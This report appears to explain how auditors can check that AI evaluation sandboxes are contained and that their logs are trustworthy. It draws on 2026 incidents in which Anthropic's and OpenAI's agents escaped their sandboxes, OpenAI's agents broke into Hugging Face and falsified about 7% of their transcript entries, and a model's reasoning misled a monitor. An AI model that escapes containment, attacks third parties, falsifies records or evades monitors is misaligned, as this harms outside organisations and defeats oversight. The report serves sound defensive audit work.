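Staff had to gather the transcripts a second time to assemble the material for METR, and the second collection included some that were missing from the first. This was an unplanned test of completeness. An auditor can run the same test deliberately by asking a team that played no part in the original search to compile the list again from the job logs and the contractor's records, and then comparing the two lists.

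Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

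Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the larger scan, so the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has the order wrong. But the article rightly describes the search as forensic work on a scale that almost no other developer could manage, and it points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

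### What remains after checking everything

An automated check of every item in the population removes sampling risk, because there is no sample. It leaves non-sampling risk, the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an incomplete list or a test that misses the fault. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a serious error.

It is usually worth checking every item when a script can do the work. A program can compare the network settings of 400 templates with the approved list in minutes, so the auditor can save sampling for work that needs a person, such as judging whether an exception was justified. But a script that looks only for direct connections will pass a misconfigured template that leaks through an internal server every time.

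Anthropic's larger search has similar limits. It covered many non-cyber evaluations but may have missed some. The first scan relied on visible signs of internet access, and a model that reached the outside through an internal system might leave few of them. The stated result also does not rule out less severe cases.

The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate system from the July and August searches. Anthropic found that this monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the reasoning, and about 50% when it contained only the actions and their results. Reasoning helped in another case, where the monitor caught an incident involving an internal research model only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. An auditor who relies on such a reviewer should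 therefore run it both with and without the model's reasoning, and follow up anything flagged in either run.

The auditor can measure how often a search misses cases by planting known ones. Engineers prepare transcripts that contain an unauthorised connection, mix them with real ones, and count how many the search finds. By the same sampling formula, if the search finds all 59 planted cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like them. The planted cases have to vary, since 59 copies of one obvious connection would show only that the search can find that connection.

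Finding the four known incidents again was a much weaker test. A search that missed half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

Randomly sampling the transcripts that the first scan did not flag would be a good way to discover a common fault in the scan, such as failing to read one type of log, but it could not rule out a handful of missed incidents. If the auditor read 3,000 of these roughly 472 million transcripts and found no incidents, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% contained one. That would still allow for up to about 472,000 transcripts with missed incidents.

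Anthropic used both a full scan and human reading to review the contractor conversations that had run without biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, a model examined every message a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the deliberate tests. Reading every unexplained case and sampling the explained ones was a sensible use of staff time, but it could not reveal any conversation that the model should have flagged but didn't.

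Other organisations have searched their own evaluations. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. An auditor who receives a result like this asks for the list of evaluations scanned and checks it against the bills, job logs and invoices. If she finds evaluations missing from the list, someone has to scan those too.

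## Testing the controls and relying on logs

Policies and interviews can both indicate that a sandbox is sealed while a program inside it has an open route to the internet. This was the situation before Anthropic's incidents, when Anthropic even told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access. Anthropic later wrote that carefully validating every internet access path beforehand, along with real-time monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. To find out whether a boundary holds, an auditor needs to see someone try a connection. She also needs reliable records of what happened when nobody was testing.

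### Watching a connection fail

The simplest direct evidence is a refused connection. The auditor picks an environment template, and an engineer starts a sandbox from it. A harmless program in the sandbox then tries to reach a test server that the provider has set up on the internet. No model needs to be running. The auditor and the provider agree on the test in writing beforehand so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

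A failed connection alone is weak evidence that the control works, because the attempt would also fail if the test server were down or the engineer had mistyped its address. The auditor therefore also needs to test connections that should succeed.

| Step | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary machine connects to the test server | Success | The server is down, so a refusal inside the sandbox would mean nothing |
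| The sandbox connects to a destination on the approved list | Success | The sandbox's network may not work at all, so the test can't show whether the block does |
| The sandbox tries to connect to the test server | Refusal | The block is off or incomplete |
| The auditor looks up both of the sandbox's attempts in the network log | Both appear, with the right times | The log is incomplete |

The last step takes a few minutes and tests the log as well as the block.

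The auditor should choose the template and the time, since staff could otherwise prepare a sandbox for the demonstration. A new sandbox may also differ from the ones in daily use, which engineers may have changed by hand. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Penetration testing* recommends test environments that closely mirror production. For a sandbox, that means the same template, network and credentials as in a real evaluation. Better still, the auditor can test a sandbox that engineers already use, between two runs.

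### Repeating the provider's own check

If the provider checks isolation before each evaluation, as Anthropic now requires for cyber evaluations, the auditor can reperform the check by picking a stored result, having an engineer recreate the configuration it came from, and running the check herself. She also finds out whether the check attempts a connection or only reads the network rule, because a check that only reads the rule will pass a sandbox where the rule exists but never took effect.

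The auditor then needs to know that the check can detect a faulty sandbox. Engineers can set up a sandbox on a separate test network, leave one connection open on purpose, and see whether the check reports it. Without this test, she can't tell whether sandboxes pass because they are secure or because the check passes everything.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its training data. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company admits that misconfigured filters had failed to remove certain transcripts from the data for several model generations without anyone noticing. Regularly running a known transcript through the filters would probably have revealed the fault much earlier.

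A provider may offer records that show no escapes instead of testing its sandbox. After the July incidents, Anthropic used automated monitors to review transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken out of the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This is useful evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of how strong the sandbox is, because most of the models may never have tried to get out.

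### Reading a specialist's test report

Most auditors lack the skills to attack a sandbox properly, so they often rely on a penetration test by a specialist firm. The firm's report is usually long and technical, but an auditor can learn a great deal from its first few pages and its list of findings.

The scope section should state which environments the testers attacked and where they started. To test containment, the testers have to start inside the sandbox and try to get out, whereas many penetration tests start from the internet and try to get in. A clean report on the provider's public website is therefore irrelevant. Under UKHSA's standard, teams should also work with the testers to include high-risk areas and known weak points in the scope. If the provider left its hacking evaluations out, the auditor should ask why.

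The date of a test matters because systems change. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government in Australia, recommends a new test after any significant change. It adds that secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. If the testers finished on 12 March and the provider replaced its container software in April, the report is evidence about the old software, and the auditor has almost no evidence about the sandboxes that ran in May and June.

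To judge the testers' independence, the auditor finds out who chose them, who set the scope, and whether the provider could edit the report. She should get a copy directly from the testing firm. The *CHECK Scheme Standard*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses to approve testing companies, makes a primary team leader accountable for each test, so the auditor has someone to call when the report is unclear.

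Auditors should spend the most time on unresolved findings. A provider may mark a finding as "closed" when an engineer writes a fix, when the fix goes live, or when a manager accepts the risk. Only a retest can show that the weakness is gone. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether the provider resolved past audit findings and whether independent auditors verified this. An auditor can apply the same standard to findings from penetration tests. For an accepted risk, the auditor asks who accepted it and when that acceptance expires.

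A test report may also omit the worst weaknesses. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use, according to ai.rud.is. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. Someone who read only the new findings would have underestimated the problem, so an auditor should request the provider's own list of known weaknesses along with the test report.

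### What a log records and who reads it

A test covers only one moment, so the auditor has to rely on logs for the rest of the audit period. She has to check each log before she can use it as evidence.

The auditor first checks what the log records. She needs records of both refused and successful connections to tell whether any connection succeeded and whether many failed attempts may have come first. If the network log covers only traffic that leaves the company, it won't include a sandbox's connection to an internal server.

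A list of alerts is also an incomplete log. Anthropic runs its monitors' output through a second-stage filter before any person sees it. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts. An auditor who reviews only the alerts that reached staff can't detect this, so she should also sample the discarded ones.

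Someone also has to read the log. In his September letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The letter also cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between its models in late May, and that nobody escalated its significance. A provider can therefore have a complete log and an observant employee and still miss an incident. The auditor asks for the reviewer's name, the review dates, and an example of something the reviewer followed up.

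### A safeguard and its log that failed together

A log with no entries can mean that nothing happened or that the log was turned off. For eleven months, one setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the record of messages they would have flagged, which made the two cases hard to tell apart. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

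Anyone who checked that record for contractor traffic would have found no flagged messages. The record would have looked the same if the filters had worked perfectly and nobody had asked anything dangerous, so it was not evidence that either was true. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic has since changed its rating for that period to low.

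Anthropic's later search flagged 378 transcripts from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, not counting those from its own teams. Such attempts should sometimes trigger a filter, so eleven months without a single entry from these testers should have looked suspicious to anyone who knew they were testing.

Anthropic could make this later search only because it had kept the raw transcripts. It had no such record for the unmonitored agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but ai.rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

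An auditor can look for gaps of this kind in three ways. She can examine the change history of both the logging settings and the network rules. She can count the log entries for each day and each group of users, and ask about any group with none. The most reliable way is to have the provider generate a harmless test event every hour, such as an attempt to reach a blocked address, and confirm that it appears in the log. If an event is missing, the log was probably not working at that time. The provider should also ensure that no single setting can turn off both a safeguard and the record of it.

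### Transcripts that an agent can falsify

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. Every case they detected was small in scale.

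This breaks an assumption of ordinary auditing. Auditors usually trust computer-generated records more than what employees tell them, because an accounting system doesn't forget things or try to look good. When its records are wrong, the usual cause is a software fault or a person with too much access. Information technology controls address both, and the amendments to AS 1105 in the Federal Register (2024) emphasise their importance.

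A transcript differs because it records a program that can act on the systems around it. If the program's score depends on how well it appears to have done a task, it may change the record to get a better score. The auditor then has to treat the transcript more like testimony from an interested party. She also can't treat the 7% as an ordinary error rate, because ordinary errors usually fall at random, while the program is most likely to falsify the entries that would count against it.

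The remedy is to write logs where the sandboxed system can't reach them. Equipment outside the sandbox records each connection as it crosses the boundary and sends the record to storage in a separate account. New entries can be added there, but no one can change or delete old ones until a fixed date. Where a record originates matters as much as where it is stored, because locked storage also preserves false entries. A network log from outside the sandbox is therefore much better evidence than the transcript for questions such as whether a run reached the internet. The transcript is still useful for learning what the model was trying to do.

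People can alter logs too. If the engineer who lifted the network block in June can also delete network logs, the lack of a record for those two days proves very little. The auditor reviews the list of accounts that can change the log storage. She can also ask an engineer to try to delete a dummy entry and watch whether the system blocks the deletion.

Auditors have no agreed measure of how secure a log must be, but the PCAOB has published a useful benchmark for a related case, in which a company passes records from outside sources to its auditor. The PCAOB's 2025 policy statement, quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), refers to "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. A log that a program inside the sandbox can write to doesn't meet that standard.

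### Comparing a log with independent records

The auditor can be more confident in a log that agrees with a record another organisation created for its own purposes, such as the cloud company's bill. Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their network, so a large charge for outgoing data from a supposedly sealed sandbox needs an explanation. A low charge is weaker evidence, since a password or a short command takes up almost no data.

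Third parties' logs can confirm particular events. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and Wijk and colleagues found that the transcripts supported this. The agreement makes the end date fairly reliable even though some of the transcripts contained false entries, but it doesn't confirm anything else in the transcripts.

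In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful file about an hour after the model uploaded it, before Anthropic had started looking for incidents. But outsiders can also miss incidents, as at least two of the affected organisations did, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing got out.

The records also have to be independent of each other. A dashboard, a monthly report and a spreadsheet may all draw on the same network log and so share its gaps. When two independent records disagree, the auditor first checks whether their clocks match, because a difference of a few minutes can make a permitted connection look as if it came from another run.

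### The limits of a passed test

Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reposted by Cybertzar, describes a penetration test as a snapshot of the systems on the day. A well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested components have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at that time. A penetration test of a sandbox covers one configuration, which an engineer may change the next morning, and only the routes that the testers thought of.

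How much this weakens the evidence depends on the type of fault. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, which a simple connection attempt would very probably have found. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, so a competent tester could have checked that sandbox for every published vulnerability and still passed it. A passed test is therefore strong evidence against misconfiguration but much weaker evidence against unknown flaws, which capable models are increasingly good at finding.

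Anthropic partly addresses this by having the model under test try to escape first, under supervision, so that the tester is as capable as the system the sandbox has to hold. A failed attempt may mean only that the model gave up early or didn't try hard, so the auditor reads the transcript to see how many approaches it tried and how long it spent. She should also check that the provider repeats the exercise for each new model, because a sandbox that held a weaker model may not hold a stronger one.

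A log can extend a test's result over a longer period. Suppose the auditor's connection attempt fails in September, and a complete change history shows that nobody has altered the network rule or the sandbox software since 13 June. She can reasonably infer that the same attempt would have failed on any day since 13 June. The September test gives no evidence about the two days in June when the block was off, so she has to rely on the network log from outside the sandbox to find out whether anything got through.

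## What internal and external auditors are able to see

The provider must give an auditor access to the relevant systems before she can export network settings, try connections or compare cloud bills with the inventory. An internal auditor usually gets more access and keeps it for longer. An external auditor has less reason to protect the company and may be able to share her findings outside it.

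| | Internal auditor | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unrestricted in principle | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
| Independence | The company employs her, but she should report to its board | She should have no stake in the company, but it usually chooses her and often pays her |
| Expertise | Knows the systems and the people, but may lack specialist skills | Can bring specialists and experience from other companies, but has to learn the systems |
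| Continuity | There all year | There for days, weeks or months |

### Setting up internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies that build the most capable models could adapt ordinary internal auditing. It draws on the Institute of Internal Auditors' professional standards and describes a team that reports directly to the board.

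Reporting to the board protects the internal auditor's work from interference by the executives she audits. If the head of infrastructure controlled her budget, he could discourage her from examining his sandboxes. The White House Accord commits companies to having an internal team check their controls, but that team counts as internal audit in this sense only if it reports to the board and not to the executives who run the controls.

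Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits test what a model does and could do. System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who can make decisions and how problems reach the board. Sandboxing fits best at the system level. Gomez and colleagues rate the cost of audits at this level, and their disruption to releases, as medium, and they think ordinary IT audit skills transfer well. A company can therefore start checking change histories and log permissions without hiring scarce AI specialists, although it will need them to interpret transcripts or attempt to escape the sandbox.

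These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Gomez and colleagues also expect system-level findings to go out of date more slowly than findings about models. That may be too optimistic for sandboxes, because an engineer can change a network rule in a minute. The levels also depend on each other. Auditors working at the system level might discover that someone lifted the network block for two days in June, but they could need a governance audit to find out why nobody felt able to refuse.

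A company can staff the team with employees, outsource it, or put an employee in charge and bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because the company can limit sensitive information to a few people. For a sandbox audit, an employee might export the settings and logs while a contractor tries to escape a test sandbox. Outsourcing everything looks more independent, but it gives more outsiders a description of unrepaired weaknesses.

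Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits. An internal team can set a different interval for each control. For example, it could compare the live network rules with the approved list every night, read the exception register every quarter and review the policy once a year. But if the auditor compares the rules every night, the control owner may stop doing so, leaving the auditor to run the control she is supposed to judge.

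The team also needs the right information. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts;
- procedural, such as system documentation and control designs;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical, such as logs, code and infrastructure.

An auditor with only the first two can judge a sandbox's design, but she needs the logs to find out whether it worked in June. Technical access creates a security risk, however, because a thief could use her notes on every sandbox's weak points.

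Gomez and colleagues list options for managing this risk, including tiered access, limits on time and volume, and a "clean room", a controlled environment where auditors can read sensitive material but can't take it away. Volume limits could ruin a sandbox audit, because an auditor who may view 100 log entries a day can't check two million runs. It would be better to let her run her own queries over the full log in a clean room and take away only the counts and the exceptions.

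Gomez and colleagues describe a design rather than a working example, and in 2025 they found little evidence that assurance at leading AI companies covered company-wide controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. An internal auditor also works for the company she audits, may own shares in it, and normally reports only to people inside it.

External auditors can use the internal auditors' work. Suppose the internal team tries to open a network connection from a randomly chosen sandbox every week. External auditors can pick a few of the stored results, repeat those tests and check the original attempts against the network log. This gives them some evidence about the months when they weren't there, although it is only as good as the internal team's records.

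### Four levels of external assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an external audit deserves. The levels mainly reflect how much the auditor has to trust the company. They are separate from reasonable and limited assurance.

| Level | What the auditor depends on | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
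| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, with a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor reviewing a sandbox might read settings files that the provider sends her. She could find an honest mistake, but she would probably miss a file that someone had altered or left out. At AAL-2, she might export the settings herself, interview staff and compare the inventory with cloud bills. That should expose most errors and some concealment. To reach AAL-4, she would probably have to establish that the provider has no undisclosed machines running models, and there is no agreed method for that.

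Many people wrote the proposal, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies, so some of them have a professional interest in more auditing. The proposal nevertheless places even the best existing practice at the lowest level.

Access has improved since then. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The access was closer to AAL-2 than in most earlier work, but access to a model gives an auditor little evidence about the network rules around it.

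Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. Her objection has less force for sandboxes, because a single successful connection can refute a claim that a sandbox had no internet access.

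### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk and colleagues investigated from inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit, and Greenblatt, who joined them as a contractor, works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report describes in unusual detail how they gathered evidence, so it is a good case for auditors to study.

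OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement contained seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

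The investigation's questions did not cover whether a containment control had worked. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigation therefore produced evidence about the agents but no assurance about OpenAI's sandboxes. Its date range also excluded some of the agents' activity. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into the company's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

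The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for it. They also couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model with changed evidence, the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

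The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, having asked for people who were investigating the incident. That request suited their questions, but an auditor of the sandbox would also have needed to speak with the engineers who ran the evaluation and whoever was responsible for its network.

The way transcripts are selected can greatly affect what investigators conclude. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents that had attacked Hugging Face. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the set and reported that it was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total.

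To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

This is the same method as tracing a cloud bill back to an inventory, and it is much better evidence than OpenAI's assurance that the set was complete. A sample of 100 still leaves some uncertainty. If the investigators had traced 97 of the 100 messages, for example, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly have been anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The test also can't detect a missing agent that read the board but never posted.

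### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

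The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to catch these errors and expect that others remain. They also found that Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make bad conduct look more innocent.

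Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. To avoid this conflict of interest, an auditor should use a model from another developer if the provider's security rules allow it. Otherwise, she can read a random sample of the transcripts in full and compare her conclusions with the model's summaries. This takes a lot of time but lets her estimate how often the summaries are wrong.

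### The critics and the investigators' reply

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise the three researchers and give OpenAI credit for inviting them. They object that three people had only six days to examine a huge amount of material, and that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they could see. They quote Greenblatt, who wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it had much fuller data. If OpenAI had not invited the researchers back, they would have published a less accurate account.

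Jackson and Ford also list warnings that OpenAI missed after one of its teams noticed the unauthorised communication in late May. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board triggered a security incident on 5 July. Both events fell within the agreed period, but the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's response to them, so the investigators couldn't have assessed it even with more days on site.

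OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering the weeks before and after the attack. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt that its researchers gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators did describe the instructions in general terms, so outside review filled at least one gap. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings and the later intrusion.

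The investigators started while OpenAI was still carrying out its own inquiry, but a later start might have meant less access to evidence and staff. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. They say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI's sharing of staff and data an excellent precedent.

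The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra as saying that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in investigators. The investigation was much better than OpenAI's account alone, but it is a poor model for a control audit because the company decided which questions were off limits.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its own 2026 incidents is broader in several respects.

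| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with an option to extend by mutual agreement |
| Transcripts | Almost all from 7 to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Result | Public report on 26 August | No public report by late November |

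Access to transcripts from outside the incident period is especially useful because it lets investigators look for earlier cases that the company overlooked. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR began its analysis. Anthropic still has to consent to any extension of the agreement, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

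Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September. If the eight weeks started that day, they ended in early November, so METR may have started later or extended the work, or it may still be writing. METR published other work on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation. There is good evidence that Anthropic promised wide access, but no evidence has been published yet of how well the promise worked.

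In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors.

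Customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of models remain off limits. A sandbox auditor can usually work without the design of a model, but the other two exclusions matter more. She may need some customer data to test whether one customer's fine-tuning job can reach another's, though dummy data would often be enough. Companies often have lawyers direct security incident investigations, which can make the findings privileged. An auditor should therefore arrange in advance to keep access to the underlying logs and settings, even if she can't see the lawyers' conclusions.

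Reuters describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. A statement that Anthropic has an external evaluator could refer to any of these tiers, so readers need to know which one applies.

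OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. METR's first project covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. thezvi also points out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a sandbox auditor would most want to know.

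Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms of the arrangement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Corroborating what people say is good practice, but if an engineer tells Apollo about an open connection and the log no longer exists, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

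### What outsiders get to read

Auditors may see far more than they can publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over the full text of reports.

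The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but some of the protections they discussed would weaken an audit. One was to have company employees observe evaluators at work. This would make it much harder for an engineer to tell an evaluator about a workaround in private. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which could make them dependent on that company for access and perhaps income.

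METR's private report on its investigation at OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

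Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic's if it had not been given access.

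Sandbox audits should need fewer redactions, because knowing that a network block was off on 11 June, for example, would rarely help a competitor train a better model. Weaknesses have to stay confidential until the provider fixes them, since publishing them would help attackers, but the contract can set a date for disclosing them afterwards. The auditor can also give the full report to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator, and give everyone else a summary or redacted version, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

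An auditor should also see the unredacted version of anything the company publishes. For its October 2025 review, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's risk report, so it could check what the public version would leave out.

### When the auditor's contact loses his job

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

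The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that some of the three fired researchers had used disappearing messages to communicate with an outside safety researcher, and that OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Because no detailed reasons are public, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

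Either way, the dismissals could harm later audits. The three wrote that colleagues were becoming afraid to speak as a result. An engineer who isn't sure what he may tell an auditor will probably tell her less, especially if the auditor's previous contact was escorted from the building. The provider's written permission for interviews should specify which channels staff may use, what they may discuss, and whom they can ask when unsure. The auditor should refuse to use any other channel, to protect the staff and to keep a record of what they told her.

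### Payment and the next invitation

External auditors are usually paid by the companies they audit, so they may hesitate to report that a sandbox was open if the company could hire someone more lenient next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and recommend waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a regulator or an industry fund could choose the auditor and pay them from a levy on all the companies.

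METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR says that AI companies have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. The credits from OpenAI paid for analysing OpenAI's own data, so they were not really a gift. METR's dependence on continued access is more serious, because it couldn't do much of its work without it.

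The OpenAI investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors admit this much, and an auditor who also collects a fee would feel at least as much pressure.

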